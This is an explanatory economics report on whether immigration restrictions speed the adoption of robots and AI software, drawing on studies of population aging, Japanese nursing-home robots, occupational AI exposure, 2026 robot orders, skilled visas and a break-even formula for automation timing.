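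The lasting restrictions in these studies had mixed results. Dairies adopted some technology after their counties introduced 287(g) agreements. Mine owners waited about two decades after the 1920s quotas to mechanize on a large scale. Multinationals responded to the H-1B cap by making lasting investments in other countries, and some opened offices in countries where they had none.

Tomato growers benefited from having time to adjust after the Bracero program ended, but home builders did not. The builders' losses grew every year for as long as Howard and colleagues could measure them, and the price of a new home began to rise only in the third year. A study that ended after one year would have missed most of the contraction. The dairy study doesn't show whether the farms that adopted new equipment later replaced the milk that other farms had stopped producing.

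## Aging workforces and robots

Population aging is the closest large-scale parallel to a lasting immigration restriction because it reduces a whole country's supply of workers for decades. A country where couples had few children in the 1980s now has fewer workers around 40, much as it would if it had turned away immigrants of that age. By comparison, losing the H-2B lottery leaves a firm without its foreign workers for a season, and the end of the Bracero program mainly affected farms in some states. Because countries age at different speeds, economists can check whether those that age faster also automate faster.

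### Where the parallel fails

Employers can predict the aging of the workforce years in advance. The people who will be 40 in 2045 are already 21, and only immigration can add to their number. A manufacturer who buys a robot that lasts 12 years can be fairly sure that workers will still be scarce when it wears out. After an immigration crackdown, employers have a reason to wait before automating, because the next government may end the crackdown. Aging should therefore lead to more automation than a restriction that removes the same number of workers.

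Retired workers also stay in the country and spend their pensions, so labor becomes scarcer than when an immigrant leaves, because businesses lose fewer sales. But older people need more care, which machines do badly, so an aging country needs more care workers while having fewer people to hire.

Population aging shrinks the age groups that do most of the physical work in factories, where robots are common. But many of the immigrants whom US policy has removed or kept out since 2025 would have worked on farms and building sites, where robots are rare.

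### Birth rates and robots in 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021) provides the main evidence. In its task-based model, middle-aged people (21 to 55) do the manual production work and older people do other jobs. When the middle-aged group shrinks, its pay rises and firms have more reason to automate production.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured aging by the number of people aged 56 or over for every 100 people aged 21 to 55. Between 1990 and 2025, that number was expected to rise by 51 in Germany and by 28 in the United States. They included forecasts to 2025 because a firm buying a robot in the 2010s should consider how easily it will find workers over the robot's life.

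They compared this measure with the growth in industrial robots per 1,000 industrial workers from 1993 to 2014 in 60 countries. They kept the number of workers fixed at its 1990 level, since otherwise a country could gain robots per worker just by losing workers. Japan is missing from this comparison because the definition of a robot used in its official count changed in 2000.

For each extra 10 older people per 100 middle-aged ones, a country added about 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers (uncertainty range about 0.7 to 2.6). The average country added 2.8 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. Aging alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in robots added, and for about half of the gap between Germany and the United States.

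Migration could distort this comparison, because booming factories attract young migrants and robots can keep them away. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not a response to robots. The estimate hardly changed, which makes the result for aging more convincing. But the method deliberately excludes changes in age caused by migration, so it can't test immigration policy directly.

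Firms seem to have planned ahead for aging. Expected aging between 2015 and 2025 had the same effect on a country's robot adoption as aging that had already happened by 2015, while aging between 1950 and 1990 had no effect.

### What the estimate implies for a closed border

After accounting for changes in the ratio of older to middle-aged people, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with slower population growth did not buy more robots. If the same holds for immigration, restricting it speeds up the spread of robots only to the extent that it makes the population older. Restrictions usually do this, because most migrants are young adults.

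A brief restriction would have a small effect. Suppose a country has 100 million people aged 21 to 55 and 70 million who are older, and a restriction reduces the younger group by 2 million. The number of older people per 100 younger ones would rise from 70 to 71.4, which implies about 0.2 more robots per 1,000 industrial workers. That is less than a tenth of what the average country added between 1993 and 2014. If the country instead lost 2 million younger people every year for a decade, the ratio would reach 87.5, which implies about 2.8 more robots per 1,000 industrial workers, as many as the average country added over that whole period.

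The calculation assumes that firms respond to fewer immigrants as they do to fewer births, so it probably overstates the effect of a restriction that employers expect to end.

### Which machines aging countries buy and invent

Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at trade and patents. The table shows the effects of having 20 more older people per 100 middle-aged ones, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States.

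| Outcome | Countries | Effect of the gap in aging |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, 1993–2014 | 60 | 3 more per 1,000 industrial workers |
| Robot imports, relative to other goods used in production | 129 | 64% higher |
| Robot exports, relative to other goods used in production | 103 | About twice as high |
| US patents related to robots, relative to all patents | 69 | 24% higher |

The export comparison, which includes Japan, suggests that aging encourages invention as well as adoption, since countries tend to export machines that their own firms have developed or improved. The patent result is less certain. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also accounted for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its total number of patents, the estimate based on birth rates fell by more than a third and became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

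Younger countries also use technology developed for aging ones. Factories worldwide installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, and more than 80% of them came from Germany and Japan. Comparing countries therefore understates the total effect of aging on automation.

Aging countries also imported more automatic welding machines, numerically controlled machines, and weaving and knitting machines. They did not import more manual tools, vending machines or farm machinery such as tractors. The effect was strongest in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and in those where robots can do much of the work, such as cars, electronics, machinery and chemicals. In the second group, aging also raised output per worker and reduced the share of income that went to workers. These results don't show how a shortage of lettuce pickers would affect automation.

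Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots for local areas of the United States, so they used the locations of robot integrators, companies that install, program and maintain robots and usually set up near their customers. About 20% of the 722 areas they studied had at least one integrator. Areas where the number of older people per 100 middle-aged people rose by 10 more than elsewhere between 1990 and 2015 were about 6 percentage points more likely to have one. Integrators can also serve customers in neighboring areas, so their locations show only roughly where robots are used.

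### South Korea, Germany and China

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes the most widely quoted measure for comparing robot use across countries. This measure, called robot density, is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

| Country | Robot density, 2024 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 |
| Singapore | 818 |
| Germany | 449 |
| Japan | 446 |
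| Sweden | 377 |
| United States | 307 |
| China | 166 |
| World average | 132 |

The same three countries lead the latest ranking, in IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). South Korea has almost three times the robot density of Sweden, which ranks fifth, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade news report.

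South Korea fits the theory best because it had the fastest aging and the most robots per worker in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. When they reduced its influence on the results in several ways, the effect of aging shrank in some tests but never disappeared. Singapore fits badly because its factories have the second-highest robot density although the country relies heavily on foreign workers. The IFR notes that Singapore has few manufacturing employees, so a small number of robots produces a high density.

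Robot density can also rise without any new robots, because factories that don't replace retiring workers have fewer employees. In an aging country, part of any increase may come from this decline in employment.

China's rank in robot density depends heavily on the estimate of its factory workforce. *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (IFR, 2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023, about level with Germany and Japan. For 2024, the IFR used updated Chinese labor statistics, and China ranked 22nd, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers. That was 17% higher than a year earlier, so density in 2023 must have been about 142 on the same basis. China has about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, but a density of 166 implies that about 120 million people work in its factories.

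Chinese firms installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). IFR expects labor shortages caused by demographic change to keep raising Chinese demand, but its president, Jane Heffner, credited the country's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*), although Europe's population did not become younger. Aging may affect how many robots a country has after twenty years, but it does little to predict how many its firms will buy in a given year.

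### Cars, exports and slow growth

Besides aging, Germany, Japan and South Korea are all rich and export many cars, and car makers use more robots than almost any other industry. These countries might have bought just as many robots with younger populations.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate accounts for income, population, schooling and world region. When they also accounted for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its robots in 1993, the estimated effect of aging fell by about a fifth. They found a similar effect when they compared the same industry across countries, such as car makers in fast-aging and slow-aging countries.

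A stricter test checked whether each country added robots faster in the period when it aged faster, 1993–2005 or 2005–2014. Comparing each country with itself removes the influence of lasting national traits, such as a tradition of engineering. The effect was about as large as before, but its margin of error just included zero. Cars and exports therefore explain some of the pattern, though probably not all of it. It is hard to say how much with only 60 countries, many of which had almost no robots.

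Another objection is that aging countries may invest less overall. *Secular Stagnation* (Restrepo and Acemoglu 2018) describes theories in which aging slows growth because older people work and produce less, or because they save more than firms want to invest. If aging does reduce investment, a country could have more robots and still have less equipment in total.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2017 that economic growth had not been slower in countries that aged faster, and suggested that automation might be the reason. But these countries could have had other advantages that hid a harmful effect of aging. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, aging can raise or lower output per worker, even after firms have developed new machines. Supporters of restriction who cite Japan or Germany as examples can therefore claim that a shortage of young workers probably led to more robots, but not that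 it made those countries richer than they would have been with more workers.

### Robots and jobs in Japan

Japan has the longest record of robot use, though its data are missing from the 60-country comparison. In *Robots and employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) studied Japan's robot use from 1978 to 2017, using records of the number and price of each type of robot that Japanese industries bought.

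Adachi and colleagues compared employment in industries where robots became much cheaper with employment in industries where they did not. Price changes differed because industries use different types of robot. The price of welding robots fell relative to that of assembly robots. Car makers do a lot of welding, while makers of electrical machinery mostly need assembly, so the car industry gained more from the change and adopted robots faster.

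Falling robot prices led industries to use more robots and employ more people. A comparison of local areas gave the same result. In an earlier version of the study, summarized by the think tank ITIF (2021), a 1% increase in robots caused by lower prices raised employment by 0.28%. The robots made production cheaper, so the industries sold more and needed more workers for the remaining tasks.

In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced both employment and wages. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out that Japan adopted robots very early and made its own. This could matter because, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots don't push wages below their earlier level when a country develops them in response to a shortage of its own production workers. But wages can fall if a country with enough workers imports the same robots.

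The Japanese result casts some doubt on the claim that restriction speeds up automation. In a simple model of an industry, robot prices affect hiring in the same direction as wages affect robot purchases, by the same symmetry as in Acemoglu's theorem. If cheaper robots lead a car maker to hire more people, then higher wages should lead it to buy fewer robots, because its cars become more expensive and it sells fewer of them.

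This doesn't directly contradict the evidence on aging. Adachi and colleagues studied changes in robot prices, not worker shortages, and an industry can hire more people by drawing them from other industries, which not every industry can do when the whole country is short of workers. But their result is a reason to doubt that Japanese firms used robots mainly to make do with fewer people.

### Robots and foreign workers in nursing homes

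Aging raises demand for care while reducing the number of people who can provide it. Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care work there has about twice as many openings per applicant as the average job, yet in 2017 care workers earned 965 yen an hour (about $10), slightly above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. One reason may be that the government sets the prices nursing homes charge, so a home that raises pay can't pass on the cost. Labor can therefore be scarce for years without a large rise in wages.

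Since 2015, Japan's prefectures (regional governments) have been able to use national funds to subsidize care robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used these subsidies to study 857 nursing homes in 2017. About 26% of the homes had robots, most commonly monitoring systems that detect when a resident has fallen or left the bed. Other robots help staff lift residents or help residents move around.

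Nursing homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues instead compared homes by how many robots their prefecture planned to subsidize per home, which ranged from none to more than one. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar job markets and shares of older people, so the plans probably didn't depend on how hard it was to hire.

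| | Homes with robots compared with similar homes without |
|---|---|
| Care workers | 28% more |
| Nurses | 39% more |
| All staff | 26% more |
| Care workers on temporary or part-time contracts | About twice as many |

Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. The number of permanent employees did not measurably change, so the extra staff were all on flexible contracts. The survey counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced ten full-time workers with twenty half-time workers would show ten more staff without providing any more hours of care.

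The estimates are also suspiciously large. They imply that robots increased staff by a quarter, but homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff in the simple comparison. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison understates the benefit because understaffed homes buy robots, which would be a sign that scarcity leads to adoption. But robots did not raise the homes' revenue, so it is hard to see how the homes paid for that many more workers. The funds for robots could also pay for recruiting workers and improving buildings. The study accounted for whether a prefecture offered this other help, but prefectures that spent generously on robots may also have spent more on recruiting and buildings.

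Robots may improve residents' care. In a later survey, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*) found that staff in homes with robots spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact, and that residents had fewer pressure ulcers. However, robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, as Lee and colleagues noted in a summary for the Cato Institute. These are correlations, and better-run homes may buy more robots.

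Robots have not ended Japan's need for foreign workers. Japan has admitted nurses and care workers from Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines under trade agreements, and in 2019 it introduced a visa for foreign workers in occupations with shortages, including care. Eggleston and colleagues found that nursing homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants. Robots don't seem to have caused the hiring, since the link disappeared when the researchers used the subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. The same homes probably tried both. Japan's experience suggests that a government can encourage automation for years and still end up admitting more foreign workers, because the machines it has don't do the jobs that are hardest to fill.

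### Aging and AI software

The link between aging and industrial robots does not extend to software. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that faster-aging countries did not import more computers or have a larger share of their patents in computers and software. Their model suggests this is because aging makes office and support workers more plentiful relative to factory workers, which lowers office and support pay and gives firms less reason to automate that work.

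That reasoning applies to older people who are still working. When many of them retire, offices can run short of staff too, and Ruggles expects this shortage to push American firms toward AI. The study's trade and patent data stop around 2015, when software could do far less office work than today's AI models can, so the data are weak evidence against that forecast. The study's strong results for robots aren't evidence for the forecast, though.

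Nursing homes may be an exception, because their most common robot is a monitoring system, and such systems increasingly use AI. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced how often they had to visit residents' rooms. A home that can't find enough night staff could use such a system to let the staff it has cover more beds, although they would still have to respond in person when a resident falls.

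## Which missing workers robots and AI software can replace

The claim's last premise is that labor scarcity affects today's robots and AI software as it affected the tomato harvester. In 1964, growers replaced braceros with machines only where a machine that did their work was already on sale. The premise therefore depends on how much of restricted migrants' work current machines can do.

### Where migrants work

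The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026) gives the occupations of 31.3 million foreign-born and 132.2 million US-born workers in 2025. Its percentages imply the following shares.

| Occupation group | Foreign-born workers | Share of all workers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 million | 45% |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 2.2 million | 38% |
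| Construction and extraction | 2.9 million | 33% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 1.9 million | 29% |
| Driving and moving materials | 2.9 million | 24% |
| Healthcare support, such as nursing aides | 1.4 million | 24% |
| Food preparation and serving | 1.9 million | 23% |
| Factory production, including meat processing | 1.8 million | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.8 million | 21% |
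| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.9 million | 17% |
| Office and administrative support | 2.2 million | 13% |
| All occupations | 31.3 million | 19% |

About 46% of foreign-born workers have jobs in the eight manual groups in this table, compared with 30% of US-born workers.

These counts include naturalized citizens, whom restrictions rarely affect. Axios' *These industries are the most reliant on noncitizen workers* (2025) reports that noncitizens are 8.3% of the workforce but 17.5% of construction workers. It also cites an Agriculture Department estimate that about 40% of crop farmworkers lack permission to work. The Washington Examiner's *Where illegal immigrants find work in the US* cites a Center for Migration Studies count of undocumented immigrants that includes roughly 575,000 construction laborers, 364,000 maids and housekeepers, and 335,000 cooks. By contrast, about two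 thirds of approved petitions for H-1B skilled-worker visas are for computer-related jobs.

### What AI software can take over

Researchers call a job exposed to AI if software could do or help with many of its main tasks. In 2022, 31% of foreign-born workers had jobs in the least exposed group and 15% in the most exposed, according to Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* Among all workers, the figures were 23% and 19%. Half of workers without a high school diploma were in the least exposed group.

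AI has improved greatly since 2022, but more recent rankings still put the same kinds of work at the top and bottom. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores US occupations by how far AI could substitute for workers, after accounting for the risk of errors. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, while highway maintenance workers score 0.015 and painters' helpers zero. More than half of occupations score below 0.3. Another measure counts only tasks that people already use AI to automate. It ranks computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts among the most exposed, according to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*.

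Suppose a roofing firm with 20 roofers and two office workers loses five roofers. AI software might prepare estimates, schedule crews and send invoices, which could save the firm one office salary. But the firm still can't cover as many roofs as before, so it also has less paperwork for the software to do.

The clearest signs that AI software may be replacing workers come from jobs in which applicants were not scarce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if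 it had grown as fast as in the others.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment fell where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them and held steady or grew where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

They don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Even if AI caused all of it, a lack of young applicants did not lead these firms to automate. A shortage of applicants should have pushed pay up, but the firms changed employment much more than pay.

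AI software is most likely to replace workers kept out by limits on skilled visas. A company that can't get a visa for a junior programmer can give some of the work to an AI coding agent, but it can't give a roofer's work to one. The best-known H-1B studies use visa limits from the 2000s, when no such software existed, so they can't show how often companies use it instead of moving the work to an office abroad.

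### Robots outside the factory

Most factory robots repeat the same motion on parts that arrive in the same position. A robot on a farm or building site has to recognize what is in front of it and adapt, because a strawberry may hang behind a leaf and every roof is different. Better computer vision has made this easier, and paying customers now use robots for some of the work.

| Workplace | Tasks that some customers pay machines to do | Tasks that people mostly still do |
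|---|---|---|
| Dairy farms | Milking, clearing manure | Treating sick cows, helping with calving |
| Vegetable fields | Thinning plants, killing weeds with lasers | Picking lettuce and strawberries |
| Building sites | Printing floor plans on concrete, tying steel bars on bridge decks | Roofing, framing, work in occupied houses |
| Cleaning | Scrubbing the floors of shops and airports | Making hotel beds, cleaning bathrooms |
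| Meat plants | Making the large cuts on pork carcasses | Trimming beef |
| Nursing homes | Detecting falls | Washing and dressing residents |

Restriction has made workers scarce in both columns, but scarcity can lead directly to adoption only in the first column. Hemminger, the dairy farmer, planned to add manure-collecting robots in a new barn in 2026, according to *What replaces deported immigrant workers?*, the Oman Observer's reprint of Appelbaum's column.

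Automating one task can also free workers for another, so a grower can fill a harvest shortage without a harvesting machine. Suppose a lettuce grower has ten people weeding and 20 harvesting, and loses six of the 30. A machine that does the work of eight weeders lets the grower move enough weeders to the harvest to make up the whole loss. This works only if the two jobs fall in the same weeks, as they often do in California's Salinas Valley, where growers plant and harvest lettuce for much of the year.

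Humanoid robots could do more because they are meant to fit into workplaces designed for people. Since 2024, the logistics company GXO has paid to use humanoids from Agility Robotics to move plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia. Warehouses employ many immigrants, but the work is closer to factory work than to housekeeping because the bins are identical and the floor is flat. In an August 2026 speech that Wallstreetcn published in Chinese, Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the North American robotics trade group, said that humanoids were attracting large investments but that widespread use would take time. He said suppliers still had to solve problems of reliability, safety, cost and user acceptance. A3's members sell robots, so his caution deserves some weight.

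If humanoids overcome these problems, they could quickly make the right-hand column of the table much shorter. Until then, a hotel that loses its housekeepers has fewer ways to automate than a warehouse that loses its packers.

### Robot orders in 2026

North American firms ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 24.8% more than a year earlier. Orders for collaborative robots, which can work next to people without a safety cage, rose by 56% to 1,831. O'Shei (2026) reports these A3 figures in *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly*. In a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, Davies (2026) links the rise to higher costs and a worsening shortage of workers.

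The third quarter of 2026 exaggerates the growth in robot orders. Orders in the first half of the year were only 2% higher than a year earlier, according to the trade publication I-Connect007, so orders for the first nine months rose by about 10%. Cobot orders grew so fast in the third quarter partly because firms had ordered few in the same quarter of 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, firms ordered 2,953 cobots, according to DBusiness' *Robot Orders Surged 6.6% in 2025 on Strong Investment in Automation*, about 60% more than in the third quarter of 2026.

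The growth in robot orders also came from industries that the immigration restrictions did not hit hardest. Makers of car parts ordered 90% more robots than a year earlier, and makers of semiconductors and other electronics ordered 98% more. Vehicle makers, traditionally the largest buyers, ordered 7.5% more.

Japanese robot makers, which ship about four fifths of their robots abroad, received 36% more orders in July–September 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Japan Robot Association's release *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). Electronics makers in China, Thailand and other Asian countries led export demand. If immigration restriction were the main cause of the growth, orders should have grown faster in North America than elsewhere.

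Figures for the whole of 2025 also give no sign that the restrictions had a large effect. US factories installed 38,400 robots, 12% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). Worldwide, installations rose by 11% to more than 600,000, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). These comparisons are crude, because US orders might have fallen without the restrictions, for example if uncertainty about tariffs had discouraged investment.

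#### Other reasons to buy robots

Tariffs can lead a firm to buy robots even if no worker leaves. Suppose a company imports a part for $10. Making it in Ohio would cost $13 by hand or $12 with a robot, so the company keeps importing. A 25% tariff raises the cost of the imported part to $12.50, and the company starts making it in Ohio with robots, which were already cheaper than making it by hand.

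If many companies bring production home (reshoring), their added demand for factory workers makes labor scarce regardless of immigration policy. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, told Davies that manufacturers face an existential problem finding workers because older workers are retiring, younger ones don't want repetitive manual jobs, and the government's reshoring policy creates more of those jobs. She didn't mention immigration. A3's *Robot Orders Accelerate in Q3 as Automation Becomes a Strategic Imperative*, the release for the same quarter of 2025, cites workforce challenges and the costs of reshoring, and IFR expects reshoring and a lasting shortage of skilled workers to keep raising US demand for robots. All three sell robots or represent companies that do, so they have an interest in presenting robots as the answer to a shortage.

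Reshoring probably explains less than these companies suggest. Davies reports that spending on building US factories has fallen since 2025 and that factory employment has barely changed. Most manufacturers are trying to get more out of their existing plants instead.

Robots have also become useful to smaller firms. Engineers can now train them in virtual environments, which cuts setup costs. Sebastian Montalvo, who runs M3 Aerospace, a Texas supplier with 11 employees, told Davies that each of its machines now needs its own operator but that one person may eventually run five. Such savings lower the break-even wage even for firms that have no trouble hiring.

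Buyers may also have ordered early to avoid a tariff on the robots themselves, most of which the United States imports. In October 2026 the White House said the Commerce Department had found that these imports threaten national security, but it put off extra tariffs because domestic makers couldn't meet demand. A firm that expected a tariff had reason to place next year's order in the summer. If many did, orders will fall in later quarters.

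### The people who build and repair the machines

A government that keeps out fruit pickers gives growers a reason to want robots. If it also keeps out engineers and mechanics, it makes robots more expensive to design, install and maintain.

Technicians who install and maintain automated systems are among the scarcest skilled tradespeople, according to a recent index by a US skilled-trades coalition that Davies cites. This shortage can stop automation even after a firm has bought the machines. Drumgoon Dairy, for example, decided to remove its robots because of it.

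Technicians' pay can matter as much as milkers' pay. In Cabrera's budget for a dairy with 120 cows, upkeep for two robots costs $16,000 a year. If a shortage of technicians raised that by 25%, the farm would pay $4,000 more. A 5% rise in milkers' pay, from $20 to $21 an hour, would add $3,833 to the value of the 3,833 hours the robots save. A policy that raised both costs by these amounts would give the farmer slightly less reason to buy robots.

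Immigration restriction is probably not the main cause of the technician shortage, since only 17% of US workers in installation, maintenance and repair are foreign-born, slightly below the share in the whole workforce. But immigrants are 21% of architects and engineers and 29% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs, which include the people who write robots' software. Hémous and colleagues found that machine makers invent less automation when college graduates' wages rise, which suggests that shortages of these workers also slow automation.

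### Skilled immigrants and invention

The quotas of the 1920s also kept out scientists. Petra Moser and Shmuel San estimate in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020) that the United States lost more than 1,100 scientists from southern and eastern Europe. They used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to identify who had come from those regions and what each person worked on.

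Moser and San then grouped scientists into narrow research fields. They compared patents by US-born scientists in fields where southern and eastern Europeans had worked before the quotas with patents in other fields. After the quotas, patents in the first group fell by about two thirds relative to the second, and the gap lasted into the 1960s. American scientists evidently gained more from working with the newcomers than they lost by competing with them. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the quotas from other possible causes of decline in those fields, but the scientists who stayed away could account for only a small part of such a large fall.

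San's two studies show opposite effects on invention because the missing workers had different jobs. After farm laborers left, inventors filed more patents for machines that could do the laborers' work. Invention fell when scientists stayed away, because there were fewer people to invent and those who remained had fewer colleagues to learn from.

The evidence on H-1B visas is more mixed. William Kerr and William Lincoln found in 2010 that when the government admitted more H-1B workers, patents by inventors with Indian and Chinese names rose in the cities and firms that relied on the program, while patents by others barely changed. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the lotteries that allocated some visas in 2006 and 2007. They found that firms that won an extra visa did not file measurably more patents than firms that lost, and that the new employee at least partly replaced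 another worker the firm would have hired.

The lottery gives a cleaner comparison, but it measures how one more worker affects one firm. Moser and San's results suggest that much of a scientist's value goes to colleagues elsewhere, which a comparison of firms would miss. Many H-1B workers also do routine programming, which nobody would expect to lead to patents. Limits on skilled visas therefore probably slow invention most when they keep out researchers, and only slightly when they keep out people who maintain a bank's software.

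### US limits on skilled visas since 2025

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The government later replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that gives better odds to higher-paid jobs. In October 2026, the Labor Department suspended several US companies from its program for sponsoring workers' green cards.

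The $100,000 payment would hardly deter a company hiring a leading AI researcher. Spread over six years, the usual maximum for an H-1B visa, it adds about $16,700 a year to the cost of the worker. That is 14% of the salary of a programmer who earns $120,000, but less than 2% for a researcher who earns $1 million. The weighted lottery also favors the researcher. Both rules mainly discourage companies from hiring junior programmers from abroad, who do the kind of work that AI software already does well. At least at first, the limits may therefore do more to encourage firms to use AI than to hinder the laboratories that develop it. Over a longer period, they could also leave the country with fewer researchers, since many leading scientists began in junior jobs.

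### Limiting skilled migration to slow AI

Anyone who wants to slow AI development, for example to give safety research time to catch up, could try to use migration policy. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States and depend on foreign talent. The think tank MacroPolo, using a count of authors at a major AI conference, found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If the government stopped admitting foreign researchers, the argument goes, these companies would have fewer researchers and make slower progress.

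The main reply is that the researchers would work elsewhere. *Don't Push Global Talent to America's Competitors* (2026), a statement by ITIF president Daniel Castro on the suspension of green-card sponsorship, argues that limits send workers and the innovation they produce to countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom. Large AI companies already have offices in London and Toronto, and US multinationals opened or expanded offices abroad when the government tightened the H-1B cap in 2004.

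Work done abroad offsets only part of the effect of visa limits. Suppose the limits keep 100 AI researchers out of the United States. Nobody has good estimates of where AI researchers would go instead, so the split here is invented. Sixty join the same companies' offices abroad, where distance from their colleagues makes them 10% less productive, 25 join foreign rivals and are just as productive there, and 15 leave the field. US companies lose the equivalent of 46 researchers, but the world loses only 21. The US loss matters to people who want the United States to stay ahead, while the world loss matters to people who fear that any country might build dangerous AI.

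Many AI safety researchers are also foreign, so immigration limits would keep some of them out. If safety research depends on a few specialists more than AI development does, the policy could leave AI less safe even if it slowed development. Losing researchers matters less if computing power is the main constraint on a project, because a laboratory with fewer people can still spend more on chips.

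By contrast, someone who wanted to slow automation would let in more low-paid workers, such as truck drivers. In Pritchett's example, US long-haul drivers earn about $23 an hour and drivers in developing countries earn around $4, while companies use AI to build self-driving trucks. In August 2025 the State Department paused work visas for foreign truck drivers, a few months after the company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston.

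But truck driving is unusual in this respect. Automating most of the work that low-paid migrants do would require better robot bodies, hands and sensors as well as better AI. Most recent progress in AI software came from work on language, code and reasoning. Admitting more roofers and housekeepers would therefore do little to slow the development of AI software, even if it slowed the spread of robots.

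## What labor scarcity adds to forecasts of AI deployment

A forecast of AI deployment predicts when firms will use machines or software for particular kinds of work. The timing depends on deployment speed, which is how fast a usable technology spreads through workplaces rather than how fast its abilities grow. Labor scarcity matters to the forecast only if it changes the dates noticeably, which depends mostly on how fast the technology is getting cheaper anyway.

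### A formula for the break-even date

Suppose a machine costs C a year today, more than the yearly pay W of the workers it would replace, but its cost falls at a steady continuous rate g, so that it costs C × e^(−gt) after t years. For slow declines, g is close to the yearly percentage decline. The machine breaks even after ln(C/W)/g years.

If an immigration restriction raises pay for good by a fraction x, the machine's cost has to fall only to W(1 + x). The firm then reaches break-even sooner by

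ln(1 + x) / g years.

C and W drop out, so a given wage rise brings break-even forward by the same amount of time whether the machine costs twice as much as the workers or ten times as much. If the machine's cost falls by 5% a year, a 5% wage rise brings break-even forward by about one year. If its cost falls tenfold a year, g is 2.3 and the same wage rise brings break-even forward by about eight days.

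The formula assumes that wages would otherwise be flat. If they are rising at a rate h, the gain shrinks to ln(1 + x)/(g + h). With machine costs falling by 5% a year and wages rising by 4%, a further 5% rise in wages brings deployment forward by six to seven months instead of about a year. If the restriction also raises the machine's cost by 5% by making engineers and technicians scarce, the deployment date doesn't change.

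### How fast robots are getting cheaper

Manufacturers' average revenue per industrial robot fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Interact Analysis reported in The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). At that rate of decline, about 3.2% a year, a lasting 5% wage rise would bring a robot's break-even date forward by about 18 months, and a 20% rise by more than five years. If wages were already rising by 4% a year, the 5% rise would bring the date forward by about eight months.

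American buyers may not have seen the full fall in robot prices. Robots are cheaper in Asia, where most of them go, and Interact Analysis says that many newer brands gave up profit to gain market share. The robot is also only part of the cost, since a factory must pay someone to install it, program it and build a safe workspace around it. If the robot makes up a third of the total and the other costs don't fall, the whole system gets cheaper by only about 1.1% a year, and a 5% wage rise brings automation forward by about four and a half years. But newer robots do more than older ones, and an estimate that allowed for this would show a faster fall in cost and a smaller effect from the wage rise.

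Higher wages could also make robot prices fall faster. Hémous and colleagues estimate that a 5% rise in low-skill wages would lead to roughly 10% to 25% more automation patents. If robot prices then fell 10% to 25% faster, they would fall as much in ten years as they otherwise would in 11 to 12.5. That is a strong assumption, and the result also requires wages to rise in every country where machine makers sell. The United States made up about a fifth of the average machine maker's market, so a rise in US wages alone would add perhaps three to six months' worth of price decline over the decade.

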